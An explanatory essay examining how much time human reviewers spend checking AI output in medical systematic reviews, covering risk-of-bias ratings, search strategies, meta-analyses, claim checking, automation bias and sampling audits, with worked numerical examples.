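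The main objection is that reading takes most of the time, and a model can do the reading. The timings from Li and colleagues support this, since finding passages took 86% of the first clinician's time. If a model had found the right passages and the clinician could trust it to miss nothing, the 52.3 minutes of checking would have been only about 5% of the time the unassisted reviewers needed.

A written rationale might shorten the checking further. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) concluded that researchers could efficiently correct nearly all of two models' errors by examining the models' rationales and comparing several assessments, according to a passage quoted by the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials. But that study used a modified version of RoB 1 that relies on explicit text, as *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*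 (2026) points out. A rationale is less useful when the paper doesn't report the relevant detail and the reviewer has to interpret the omission.

Li and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the quick checks, which left most of the model's errors uncorrected. The 52.3 minutes come to about 19 seconds per judgement. The first clinician corrected 13 of 42 wrong ratings, which raised accuracy from about 74% to 82%. The second corrected 18 of 43, which raised it from about 73% to 84.5%. Neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one.

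The clinicians may have deferred to the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have been influenced by reading the model's explanation supporting its rating. But the passages may also have lacked information that was elsewhere in the paper, or the clinicians might have made the same mistakes on their own. The study had no group of clinicians working without the model, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

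Lunan and colleagues' checkers worked at a similar pace, taking eight minutes for 22 questions. That is about 22 seconds each, or somewhat more if the answers let them skip some. They probably couldn't have reread the paper for each question in that time. The AI tool had an accuracy of 0.71 before the check, but the abstract doesn't report how many errors remained afterwards. The volunteers who used RobotReviewer spent about three minutes on each judgement and saved little time overall.

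Some of those volunteers worried that the suggestions would make people lazy, or that reviewers would read only the highlighted text. Soboczenski and colleagues reply that people still spent more than 12 minutes per paper and edited over a third of the highlights. This is fairly good evidence that the volunteers read the papers, but weaker evidence that they reached their own ratings, since they changed only 9% of the suggested ratings. Without a reference set of correct ratings, nobody can tell whether the other 91% were right or the volunteers just went along with them.

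Experts don't accept everything a model suggests, however. When Hevia and colleagues had experts use ROBoto2, their web tool for RoB 2, on 276 trials, the experts replaced 42.4% of the answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model. Without those changes, the system would have rated 101 of the trials as high risk, while the experts rated 47 that way. Hevia and colleagues warn that seeing the model's answers may still have influenced the experts. They did not time the work, but the team reported using the time saved to look for better evidence, so timing it might have shown little difference.

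Part of the check needs no human judgement. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the model sometimes gave a domain a rating that didn't follow from its answers. When the researchers used a spreadsheet to apply the RoB 2 flowchart to those answers, agreement with the reviewers on whether people had kept to their assigned treatment rose from 55% to 95%. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) extends this idea with automatic tests of whether a model's answers, domain ratings and overall rating are consistent. People can then concentrate on checking the answers, starting with those that determine which later questions apply.

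A team worried about deferring to the model can have one person assess every trial without seeing the model's ratings, and use the model in place of the second person. Jardim and colleagues suggest this use for RobotReviewer, after finding that reviewers accepted 83% of its ratings and 81% of each other's. We can make a rough estimate of the time this would take from Li and colleagues' figures. One reviewer took 947 minutes, or 5.9 minutes per judgement. If that reviewer then reconsidered the roughly 42 judgements the model got wrong, and each took as long as the first time, the total would be about 1,200 minutes, about a quarter more than for one person working alone. Two people took 2,035 minutes, excluding the time they spent settling their 12 disagreements, so the ratio would be about 0.59, and lower if that time were counted. Jardim's reviewers were reluctant to give up the second person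 because they valued the discussions in which they settled their differences.

### Rating the certainty of the whole body of evidence

After assessing each trial, Ruth and Daniel rate how certain the combined evidence is for each outcome. Most health reviews use a system called GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or trials that contradict each other.

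Suppose a model rates the evidence on blood pressure as moderate because three trials with some concerns carry 60% of the weight in the meta-analysis. Daniel can check the 60% in a minute, but to decide whether it justifies lowering the rating, he has to consider how serious the concerns are and whether those three trials showed a larger effect than the other seven. If he has already accepted a doubtful "probably yes" on concealment in several trials, the certainty rating may be too high even if the model applied GRADE correctly.

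Published timings of people checking AI-made certainty ratings are hard to find. Guyatt (2026) writes in *GRADE Meets AI* that AI tools for evidence synthesis, including those that rate certainty, are not yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. Ruth and Daniel have only two outcomes to rate, so redoing both ratings from scratch would add little to their total hours.

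## Checking the search, the statistics and the written conclusions

Ruth and Daniel could check the screening, the extraction and the risk-of-bias ratings one item at a time. A search strategy, a meta-analysis and a written conclusion are harder to split up, because each depends on choices that affect the whole review. There is also less data on how long these checks take. Librarians have reported how long they take to build and review searches, but only for searches written by people. The times below for checking statistics and text are rough estimates from worked examples.

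### How long it takes to review a search

Suppose a model has written the search strategy for the review of text-message reminders, and a librarian checks it with the PRESS checklist, which McGowan, Sampson and colleagues updated in *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies* (2016). The librarian checks six things: whether the strategy fits the review question, the use of "and", "or" and "not", the subject headings (standard labels that indexers attach to papers), the ordinary search words, the spelling and line numbers, and limits such as dates.

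Checking the search strategy usually takes two hours or less, although that figure comes from only 11 reviewers in one trial. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments, took a median of three hours, which included checking the strategy against its own guideline.

The librarians surveyed for *It takes longer than you think* took a median of five hours to build a search strategy and another three to translate it for other databases. The experts surveyed by McGowan and colleagues preferred to review a strategy before translation, so it is fairer to compare checking time with the five hours alone. A two-hour check takes 40% as long as building the strategy, and IQWiG's three-hour check takes 60% as long. The librarians reported their hours from memory, and their average total of 26.9 hours may be high, since *A decade of systematic reviews* found an average of 14.7 hours per review in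 the records of one New York library service.

Some librarians work much faster. Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of a new method for librarian‐mediated literature searches for systematic reviews*, report a median of 60 minutes at a hospital in Rotterdam, from the first interview with the researchers to finished searches in every database. The librarians used small programs that converted the syntax almost automatically. The pooled figure from earlier studies was 12.8 hours. A two-hour check would take about a sixth as long as the search took in those studies, and twice as long as it took in Rotterdam. A librarian who can build a search in an hour can probably review one faster, but Bramer and colleagues did not time that.

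Translation is the one part of the search where people have been timed correcting a machine's output. *Improving the translation of search strategies using the Polyglot Search Translator* (Clark, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that compared 174 translations made with a conversion tool and 192 made by hand. Translations took an average of 31 minutes with the tool and 45 without, a ratio of 0.69, and contained an average of 8.6 errors with the tool and 14.6 without. Most of that improvement was in errors that return too many irrelevant records. Errors that could lose relevant studies fell only from about eight per translation to seven, counting each repetition of the same mistake. The errors in the assisted translations remained after participants had checked and corrected them as they saw fit, though the trial ended in 2018 and current models may leave fewer.

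### Studies that the search never returns

Reading a search strategy is a good way to find mistakes in what it contains. If the model joined "text message" and "SMS" with "and" instead of "or", the search will return only papers that use both terms. A librarian can see this in seconds. Such errors are also common in searches people write. McGowan and colleagues describe a study of 83 reports that manufacturers submitted to NICE, which issues health guidance in England. At least 48 had errors in syntax or in words such as "and" and "or".

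A reader can also suggest missing search terms, which sometimes turn up more studies. In one set of 47 searches for rapid reviews, peer review added relevant studies to 20. In a later study of 200 rapid reviews, which Duffy and Lefebvre summarise in an appraisal of research on searching, reviewed strategies returned extra records in 75% of cases, but only 4% of those records ended up in the reports. The librarians had built the original searches quickly, so a more careful search might gain less from peer review.

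The check also has to come early enough to change the search. In the trial with 11 PRESS reviewers, the original searchers left 97% of the strategies unchanged. Duffy and Lefebvre point out that only one searcher disagreed with the comments. In nearly all the other cases, the report was too far along for the search to be changed.

Even a careful, early reading of the search strategy can't show which relevant papers it misses. A missed trial might call its text messages "mobile prompts", a phrase that neither the model nor the librarian included. Or an indexer may have left off the expected subject heading. McGowan and colleagues cite a study in which 21 of 501 articles relevant to breast cancer patients lacked the heading for breast cancer.

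A second search can reveal some of them. In *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies Built Using a Text‐Mining Word Frequency Tool*, Dullea, Carrigan and colleagues (2026) had three librarians search the medical database MEDLINE for 12 reviews. Each librarian had more than 20 years' experience. One librarian built each search in the usual way, and an outside librarian checked it with PRESS. The other two worked separately, using a tool that counts the words in papers already known to be relevant.

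In a review about the cost of disease outbreaks, the conventional search, which had passed peer review, found 58% of the included studies. Two other librarians used the same word-counting tool, starting papers and instructions, but one found 84% and the other 39%. These percentages are consistent with 18, 26 and 12 of 31 studies. The conventional search did at least as well as the alternatives in the other reviews, so the word-counting tool is no replacement for it. But only a comparison with other searches could show how much this one had missed. The full review also drew on other databases and sources, which limited the effect of these omissions.

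This check takes much longer than reading. Suppose Ruth and Daniel pay a second librarian to spend five hours on an independent search, which returns 300 new records. At the 1.04 minutes per record that Figalová's reviewer took, one person would need about five more hours to screen them. The check would then take about ten hours, twice the median time for building the original strategy. It still couldn't prove that the search was complete, since both librarians may have missed the same trial. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* reports that researchers consider completeness impossible to measure directly.

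A quicker test is to check whether the search finds relevant studies that the team already knows. *Routine development of objectively derived search strategies* (Hausner, Waffenschmidt and colleagues, 2012) describes how IQWiG tested a search on a radiation treatment for prostate cancer. IQWiG took 38 relevant papers from three earlier reviews, used 25 to choose the search terms and kept 13 to test the finished search, which found all 13. The test takes little time once somebody has collected the papers. It also measures the search's performance, which PRESS does not do, as Hausner and colleagues note.

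Finding all 13 papers shows only that recall is at least about 79%, at 95% confidence. The true figure may be lower than that, because earlier reviewers had found these papers and their searches may have missed the same obscure ones as the machine's search. Ruth and Daniel could use the test only if someone had reviewed a similar question before.

A review team would have good reason to test an AI-written search on its own topic instead of relying on the model's average performance. Dullea and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers trained on 10,346 pairs of review descriptions and searches. On 57 reviews its sensitivity was 85%, but the middle half of the results ranged from 40% to 100%. That model dates from 2024, and a current one may do better. A librarian would still find it hard to tell from reading a fluent search strategy whether its sensitivity was 40% or 100%.

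### Recalculating a meta-analysis

Checking the arithmetic of a meta-analysis is easy if the extraction table is correct. Suppose the model combines three of Ruth and Daniel's trials. In trials A and B, from the earlier example, blood pressure fell by 4 points (standard error 1) and 1 point (standard error 2). In trial C, it didn't change (standard error 1).

The three weights are 1, 0.25 and 1, so the combined drop is

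(1 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 2.25, or 1.9 points.

Its standard error is 1 ÷ √2.25, or 0.67, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 3.2. This takes perhaps five minutes with a calculator, and ten trials in a spreadsheet wouldn't take much longer. Daniel has redone the whole calculation, so checking it takes about as long as producing it, but that hardly matters when both take minutes.

The calculation assumes that reminders have the same true effect in every trial and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects model drops this assumption and lets the true effect vary from trial to trial. To use it, Daniel first multiplies each weight by the squared distance between that trial's result and the combined one, and adds up the products. The total, Q, is 8.2. If only chance were at work, it would average 2, the number of trials minus one. He then estimates how much the true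 effects vary:

τ² = (Q − 2) ÷ (Σw − Σw² ÷ Σw) = 6.2 ÷ 1.33, or about 4.7.

Here w stands for the original weights. Adding 4.7 to each squared standard error gives new weights of 0.18, 0.12 and 0.18. The combined drop barely changes, but the interval becomes much wider:

| Analysis | Combined drop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trials A, B and C, same true effect | 1.9 points | 0.6 to 3.2 |
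| Trials A, B and C, random effects | 1.8 points | −1.1 to 4.6 |
| Trials A and B only, same true effect | 3.4 points | 1.6 to 5.2 |

The arithmetic is correct in all three rows, but depending on which row the model chose, the review could conclude that reminders have a small, uncertain or fairly large benefit. Recalculating would confirm the arithmetic whichever row it chose.

To decide which row belongs in the review, Daniel has to know why trial C differed. Perhaps almost everyone in it was already taking their tablets, so reminders had little to improve. He would then have to judge whether the trial answers the same question as the other two, and whether he would have left it out before seeing its result. He also has to know that three trials give only a very rough estimate of τ², so the wider interval isn't automatically the right one. He has to check the choice of outcome too, because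 if the trials report several blood pressure readings at three and six months, the model could calculate the average correctly but use the wrong reading.

A detailed protocol makes the analysis much easier to check. If Ruth wrote down the outcome, the time point and the statistical model before the search began, Daniel can compare the analysis with her plan in a few minutes. But to check whether the plan was sensible, somebody would have to repeat the difficult thinking she did when she wrote it.

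Protocols also leave some decisions until the data have been collected. Dullea and colleagues had planned to explore a meta-analysis of their 12 reviews, then decided that the reviews differed too much to combine. A second researcher independently checked their data handling and analysis. To check the decision not to combine the reviews, that researcher would also need to know how a search for studies of cancer screening differs from one for policies on fertility treatment, and whether the difference matters.

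### Checking the text claim by claim

Suppose the model's draft includes the sentence "Three trials with 900 adults found that reminders lowered blood pressure by 1.9 points after six months." Daniel can split it into four claims, about the number of trials, the number of people, the size of the drop and when it was measured. He compares each claim with the extraction table or the meta-analysis, marks it as supported, contradicted or missing from the source, and corrects it if necessary. To check a statement about someone else's research, he has to open the cited paper.

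A full draft might contain 150 claims. Daniel would need 50 minutes to check them at 20 seconds each, the time Sercombe's checkers spent on each extracted field, or two and a half hours at a minute each. Writing a full paper usually takes much longer, so checking the claims on the page probably saves time.

The sentence about 900 adults may pass on all four points and still mislead, because the draft omits two problems. The random-effects interval includes zero, and almost all of the apparent benefit comes from trial A, where the allocation may not have been concealed. Daniel has no statement about either problem to mark as wrong.

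Emphasis is just as hard to check this way. The model could write that blood pressure fell in two of the three trials, or that one of the two most precise trials found no change. Both statements are true, but they leave readers with different impressions. The model can also put the most favourable outcome in the abstract and the main limitation near the end without making a false claim.

To find what the draft leaves out, Daniel has to start from the evidence. He can use the tables and risk-of-bias forms to list the results and limitations that a fair summary would include, then look for each one in the text. That list is close to an outline of the discussion section, so making it takes much of the thinking needed to write the section. A general reporting checklist can remind him to look for a paragraph on limitations, but he needs to know the trials to tell whether that paragraph covers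 the important ones.

### Screening and writing in two liver reviews

In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models repeat two published reviews, one of a drug for people with cirrhosis and one of blood thinners for clots in the vein that supplies the liver. They used GPT-4o for screening and o1 for writing, both of which are now old models.

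Screening took about three hours for one topic and two for the other, compared with an estimated 62 and 30 hours by hand. The estimates are based on about 3.5 and 3.9 minutes per record and include duplicates that a team would normally remove first. Without the duplicates, they fall to about 41 and 24 hours.

The two and three hours cover writing the prompt and code and running the model. Zou and colleagues don't list the time people spent labelling 100 abstracts per topic to tune the prompt and another 100 to test it. At the same reading speeds, this labelling would add about 12 and 13 hours, raising the cost ratios to roughly 0.36 and 0.62. These ratios still leave out the time needed to check the records the model kept. The reported saving of more than 90% is therefore much larger than a team starting from scratch could expect on reviews of this size.

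The models then wrote ten complete drafts on each topic. For the meta-analysis, o1 itself chose whether to combine the studies, which statistical model to use and how to measure differences between the studies, so anyone checking these drafts would have had to judge these choices as well as the arithmetic.

A separate copy of o1 scored the drafts against PRISMA 2020, a standard checklist of what a review should report. Introductions earned 91% of the available points, methods sections 74% to 80%, results 68% to 75% and discussions 52% to 65%. The results sections gave wrong sample sizes, effects and confidence intervals, left out important outcomes, and in several cases described findings that did not exist. The discussions built on these mistakes. Zou and colleagues conclude that the drafts needed rigorous manual checking, but they don't report how long such checking takes, so the study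 can't show whether drafting with AI saved any work.

On ten drafts that a person also scored, the model's scores closely matched the person's, with coefficients of 0.87 to 0.99 for every section except the title, where the model gave all the drafts full marks. A team could probably leave this kind of check to a model. But PRISMA mainly covers whether a review reports something, such as an effect with its confidence interval. A draft can report both in the right format with the wrong numbers, so someone still has to compare the numbers with the trials.

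### Expected savings and trust in CoSLR

People may approve a draft without making that comparison, even when the software requires their approval. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a system built on GPT-4o that helps with a review from the research question to the final report. It stops three times and waits for the user to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the report. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, each used it for about 15 minutes.

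Most participants expected CoSLR to save time. Nearly half expected to save 25% to 50%, and another 27% expected more than half. But the question offered only positive answers, and no participant completed a full review. When a different question let participants say that CoSLR was no more efficient than their usual method, or less efficient, 29% did. Islam and colleagues state that these are expectations and that they did not measure the time saved.

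They also asked how much participants trusted the summaries and reports without additional human checking. The average was 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 22 of the 63 participants (35%) chose 4 or 5. Those who expected larger time savings tended to report more trust, although the correlation was modest (0.30). Participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three that CoSLR already required, so a high score doesn't show that they would skip checking altogether. The study didn't test whether the reports were accurate, so we don't know whether the trust was justified.

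The short session left little time for checking. Participants had 15 minutes to choose a topic, search, select and upload papers, ask questions and produce a report. Even if they had spent all 15 minutes checking, at 20 seconds per claim they would have checked only 45 claims. CoSLR also let them approve the report with a single confirmation. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort at the riskiest points, for example by having users open a cited source or confirm particular claims against the evidence. Almost 70% of participants said they would prefer more chances to step in manually, and some asked for clearer links between the text and the papers behind it.

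## What quick checks miss and how to direct them

A quick check saves time only if it finds the errors. Long before AI could fill in an extraction table, reviewers tested whether checking each other's work did this. They compared having one person extract the data and another verify it with having two people extract it independently.

### How many errors people find in each other's work

*Comparison of single versus double data extraction* (Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, 2006) compared single extraction with verification to double extraction on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders, using a different pair of reviewers for each method. Single extraction with verification left 21.7% more errors but took 36% less time. It saved 49 minutes per trial, which implies that it took about 87 minutes instead of 136. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction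 quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports that the two methods agreed only 28% of the time, yet the results of six meta-analyses hardly changed.

A larger randomised trial found almost no difference in errors between extraction plus verification and independent extraction. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report that 26 pairs of people extracted data from 48 studies, with a median of 121 items per study. Extraction plus verification took about 90 minutes per study and independent extraction took 142, and both left errors in 17% of items. The trial's final analysis put the error rates at 16% for verification and 15% for independent extraction, and the time difference at 66 minutes. One percentage point of 121 items is 1.2 errors, so independent extraction took about 55 extra minutes for each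 error it avoided. Because the error rates are rounded to whole percentages, the true figure could be under half an hour or many hours.

For some studies, the pairs verified each item using software that linked it to its place in the paper. This took 20 minutes longer than ordinary verification, probably because people had to make the links themselves. The error rate was 17%. Links let later readers trace each item to its source, but here they didn't help the verifiers find more errors.

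Both methods leave a lot of errors. Gartlehner's slides give error rates from several studies of 34% to 36% for one person working alone, 16% to 24% with verification, and 14% to 16% with two independent extractions. If these are comparable, a verifier removes very roughly half of a colleague's errors. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, found a smaller effect in a trial with 100 postgraduate students. Before double-checking, 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the non-drug trials had an extraction error. Afterwards, 45% and 40% still did, so the check removed all the errors from only about a third of the affected trials.

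A more experienced checker may not do much better. Mathes and colleagues describe a study in which extractors with little, moderate and substantial experience all made errors in about a quarter of items. The least experienced took 200 minutes, compared with 149 and 163 for the others.

### Planted errors in AI output

To measure how many of an AI's errors people catch, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. The experiment closest to systematic reviewing is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about conservation research. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong.

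One group could open the full article. Another saw the three passages that best matched the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. The model had been told to justify the answer, but its explanation sometimes contradicted the answer instead.

Irons and colleagues report each group's accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answer. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people caught is

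(accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6.

For the full article, this is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 74%. The same calculation for all three groups gives these results per 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong:

| What people saw | Checking time | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 76 min | 22 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Three passages | 55 min | 24 | 11 | 2.3 |
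| AI explanation | 42 min | 12 | 1 | 3.5 |

The times are approximate because the reported averages cover only the answers that people judged correctly.

People with the AI explanation were the fastest and missed 18 of the 30 errors. Their overall accuracy was still 81%, not significantly lower than the other groups', because they accepted nearly every answer and most of the answers were right. They were also as confident as the others. A team that measured only speed, accuracy and confidence would probably have chosen the explanations.

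Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. These participants had little stake in the data, so professional reviewers might be more careful. But many of the planted errors were easy to spot, such as a study in Scotland that the AI placed in Canada. A number from the wrong follow-up visit would be harder to catch.

Experts miss many errors too, although most of the evidence comes from other fields. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 29% of errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. The two clinicians who checked risk-of-bias ratings for Li, Chen and colleagues had similar rates, correcting 31% and 42% of the model's wrong ratings.

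A wrong suggestion can also lead experts into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

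A person can avoid this bias by working first, as Helms Andersen and colleagues propose. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted every comparison from a set of papers, GPT-4 (now an old model) checked their entries against the source, and a person settled any disagreements. This can improve quality, but it saves none of the first person's time.

### What one more caught error costs

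Minutes per error caught is a useful way to compare checks, but it can mislead because it leaves out the errors each check misses. In the CSIRO experiment, checking took 3.5 minutes per error caught with either the full article or the AI explanation, but people with the explanation missed more than twice as many errors. A better measure is the extra time per additional error caught. Using the passages instead of the explanation takes about 13 more minutes per 100 answers and catches 12 more errors, or roughly one minute for each. The slower check saves time overall if a wrong number would take more than a minute to correct later.

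The cost per error also depends on how many errors there are. If checking one item takes t minutes, a share e of the items are wrong, and the checker catches a share d of those, each caught error costs

t ÷ (e × d) minutes.

With the three passages, t is 0.55 minutes and d is 0.81. At an error rate of 30%, that gives 2.3 minutes. A better model with an error rate of 3% would raise it to 23 minutes, even if people stayed as alert. They might not, since people tend to overlook things that rarely appear.

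Lijo uses a similar idea to work out how long a check should last. In his model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where e is about 2.718 and κ is the average time to find an error. Suppose κ is five minutes and 10% of drafts contain an error. Checking each draft for five minutes finds 63% of the errors, which works out to 79 minutes of checking per error found. Another five minutes on each draft finds a further 23%, at 215 minutes per error. If an error takes ten minutes to fix now and ten hours to deal with later, the checker should stop after about 12 minutes, when 0.85% of drafts still contain an error.

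If only 2% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time falls to about four minutes, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with one. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't make the drafts that go out more accurate, until its error rate is so low that checking isn't worthwhile. The formulas assume the checker knows the error rate, and a checker who thinks it is a tenth of its true value will stop too soon.

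Lijo tested this with a language model that checked short financial briefs and could look up any of nine lines in company accounts. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the checker was given this rate, it looked up almost everything and missed no errors. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. The checker missed errors only in lines it hadn't looked up. The result doesn't apply directly to people, but a review team that relies on a tool's advertised accuracy could also check too little.

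### Using confidence scores to choose what to check

If a model can flag its doubtful answers, people can check those and skip most of the rest. Disher, Janoudi and Rada (2024), in *Agentic AI for Streamlining Title and Abstract Screening*, tested this with Loon Lens, an AI screening tool that labels its confidence in each decision as low, medium, high or very high. They compared its decisions with those of human reviewers on 3,796 records from eight finished reviews. Decisions labelled low or medium confidence made up 5.1% of the total but 60.6% of the errors.

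The next table adds reading times, assuming 1.04 minutes per record, the speed of Figalová's experienced reviewer. The omissions follow from the sensitivity that Disher and colleagues report for each label.

| Confidence | Records | Reading time | Errors | Minutes per error | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 194 | 3.4 hours | 103 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 669 | 11.6 hours | 35 | 20 | 2 |
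| Very high | 2,933 | 50.8 hours | 32 | 95 | 0 |

Reading the 194 doubtful records is worth the time. Nearly all the errors there are false inclusions, meaning irrelevant records that the tool kept. Finding one takes about two minutes, while fetching and reading the full paper would take eight or nine. Removing all 102 false inclusions would save one reader about 14 or 15 hours at the next stage.

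The labels were less helpful for finding omissions, which do more harm. Loon Lens wrongly rejected three relevant records, two of which were labelled "high". A team that followed the recommended check would have found 60.6% of all errors but only one of the three omissions.

A team looking for omissions only needs to read the records that the tool rejected. Loon Lens rejected 3,345 records, which would take 58 hours to read. The 642 of these with a confidence label below "very high" would take about 11 hours and include all three omissions. The labels could therefore cut the reading by about four-fifths, but only if the team knew in advance to include records labelled "high". Because there were only three omissions across eight reviews, it would be risky to assume that the same cut-off would work for another review.

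### When two models agree

Another way to find doubtful answers is to give the same task to two models and check the answers on which they differ. *Collaborative Large Language Models for Automated Data Extraction in Living Systematic Reviews* (Khan, Ayub and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, on papers about prostate cancer trials. The models agreed on 342 of 391 answers, and 94% of the shared answers were right. On the 49 answers where they disagreed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

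Disagreement was therefore a good sign of error. A person who checked the 49 disputed answers would have found Claude's version wrong about half the time. But about 20 of the answers the two models agreed on were also wrong, and nothing marked them as doubtful. If the models had made mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on only about four of the 391.

Models make the same mistakes partly because they read the same confusing papers. Suppose the abstract for one of Ruth and Daniel's trials gives the number of adults who took part as 412, but a footnote to the results table shows that only 386 had their blood pressure measured at six months. Both models enter 412 as the number analysed. Their answers match, so the software marks the item as settled and Daniel never checks the paper. A third model might well make the same mistake.

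The items that models get wrong are often hard for people too. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* compared an AI platform with human reviewers. The reviewers had disagreed with each other on 61% of the items where the AI made an extraction error.

Khan and colleagues then used a method called cross-critique on the 49 disputed answers. Each model was given the other's answer with the source and could revise its own. The models came to agree on 25 of the 49, and 76% of those answers were right. This saved a person 25 checks but let about six more errors through unmarked. About one in four of those 25 answers was wrong, compared with one in 17 of the answers on which the models had agreed from the start. A team with time for more checks should therefore start with answers that the models changed after a disagreement.

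Newer models still share errors. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 items from eight studies of repeat knee surgery. The models gave the same answer on 342 items, but both were fully correct on only 315, so at least 27 of the shared answers were incomplete. Both were plainly wrong on another 15, and the paper doesn't report how often they gave the same wrong answer. Its headline result is that at least one model was fully correct on 95% of items, but its own breakdown adds up to 339 items, or 88%.

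If Ruth and Daniel used two models with the error rates that Khan and colleagues found, the models' answers would differ on about 26 of the 210 facts. Daniel could extract those 26 again in about 20 minutes, at 47 seconds each, which is an hour less than the 80 minutes he would need to check all 210 at 23 seconds each. But about 11 errors would remain among the 184 facts on which the models' answers matched. To find them, he would have to check all 184, which would take another 71 minutes. That is at least six and a half minutes per error found, and more if he missed some.

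### Asking a model to find the mistakes

A model can also check a finished table, whether a person or another model made it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a human extraction table for ten sources and asked a model to review it. The model caught two of the 61 faulty cells: one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four pieces of random text. It approved all seven wrong descriptions of a source's objective and all 40 cells that the researchers had filled by swapping rows or columns, and it cited page numbers in support of some of the wrong cells.

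A tool designed for the job did much better in *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. If a person took two minutes to examine each flagged mistake, they would spend only about 2.4 minutes per real one. In a separate test, the tool found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Current models would probably find more.

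Such a tool is a good way to find extra errors, but a team can't assume the table is correct when the tool finds nothing. With a recall of 60%, it would miss four of every ten errors, and the team would still have to check the rest of the table or accept those errors.

### The cost of trusting the flags

Before people can skip the unmarked items in a new review, they need evidence that few of those items are wrong. *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders* (Cai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a review protocol, describes a test for this. Two people independently screen a random 10% of the records, and two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen the same ones. The team uses the models on the rest only if each model agrees with the people on at least 90% of the records and the models agree with each other on at least 95%.

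Those thresholds are easier to meet than they look, because most records in a search are irrelevant. In Ruth and Daniel's review, 60 of the 1,000 records deserve a full reading, so a random 100 would contain about six. A model that rejected everything would agree with the human reviewers on about 94 of the 100. Two such models would always agree with each other, so they would pass both tests without finding any relevant studies. Cai and colleagues will also measure sensitivity, which would expose this, but they set no minimum for it.

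The human answers used for the test also contain errors. *Accuracy of study selection in systematic reviews* analysed 329,332 screening decisions in 25 reviews and found that individual reviewers had a false exclusion rate of about 11%. Double screening the test records reduces these errors but adds to the cost.

Even after the models pass, Cai and colleagues will not base any final decision on them alone. A person will decide when the models disagree on a record, and people will verify every record that either model flags. The protocol is unclear about whether people will also look at records that both models reject, which is where any studies that both wrongly excluded would be.

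A more demanding test would require the models to find nearly all the relevant records. Supporting a claim of 95% recall takes about 59 relevant records, as it did for the hidden records in a ranked list, with none missed by both models. Ruth and Daniel's whole review has only 60, so they would both have to read nearly all 1,000 records to find enough. That would take about 35 hours between them and leave almost nothing for the models to screen.

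The test takes less work for data extraction, because every item counts towards the sample, not just the relevant ones. By Lijo's rule of thumb, Daniel would need to check 150 of the agreed facts and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% are wrong. That would take almost an hour, while checking all 184 would take 71 minutes. If 6% of the agreed facts were wrong, as Khan and colleagues found, he would see about nine errors and have to check the rest anyway.

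*Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* sets out a similar audit in more detail. People check 200 random items or 10% of the total, whichever is greater. They accept the AI's extraction if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is no more than 8%. If the extraction fails, they check more items and adjust the tool, and if the final error rate is above 5%, they review everything by hand. With 200 items, the usual approximation for the interval allows at most nine errors. A tool with a true error rate of 5% would therefore pass less than half the time, although the protocol estimates its chance of passing at about 80%. A team using these rules should plan for more than one round.

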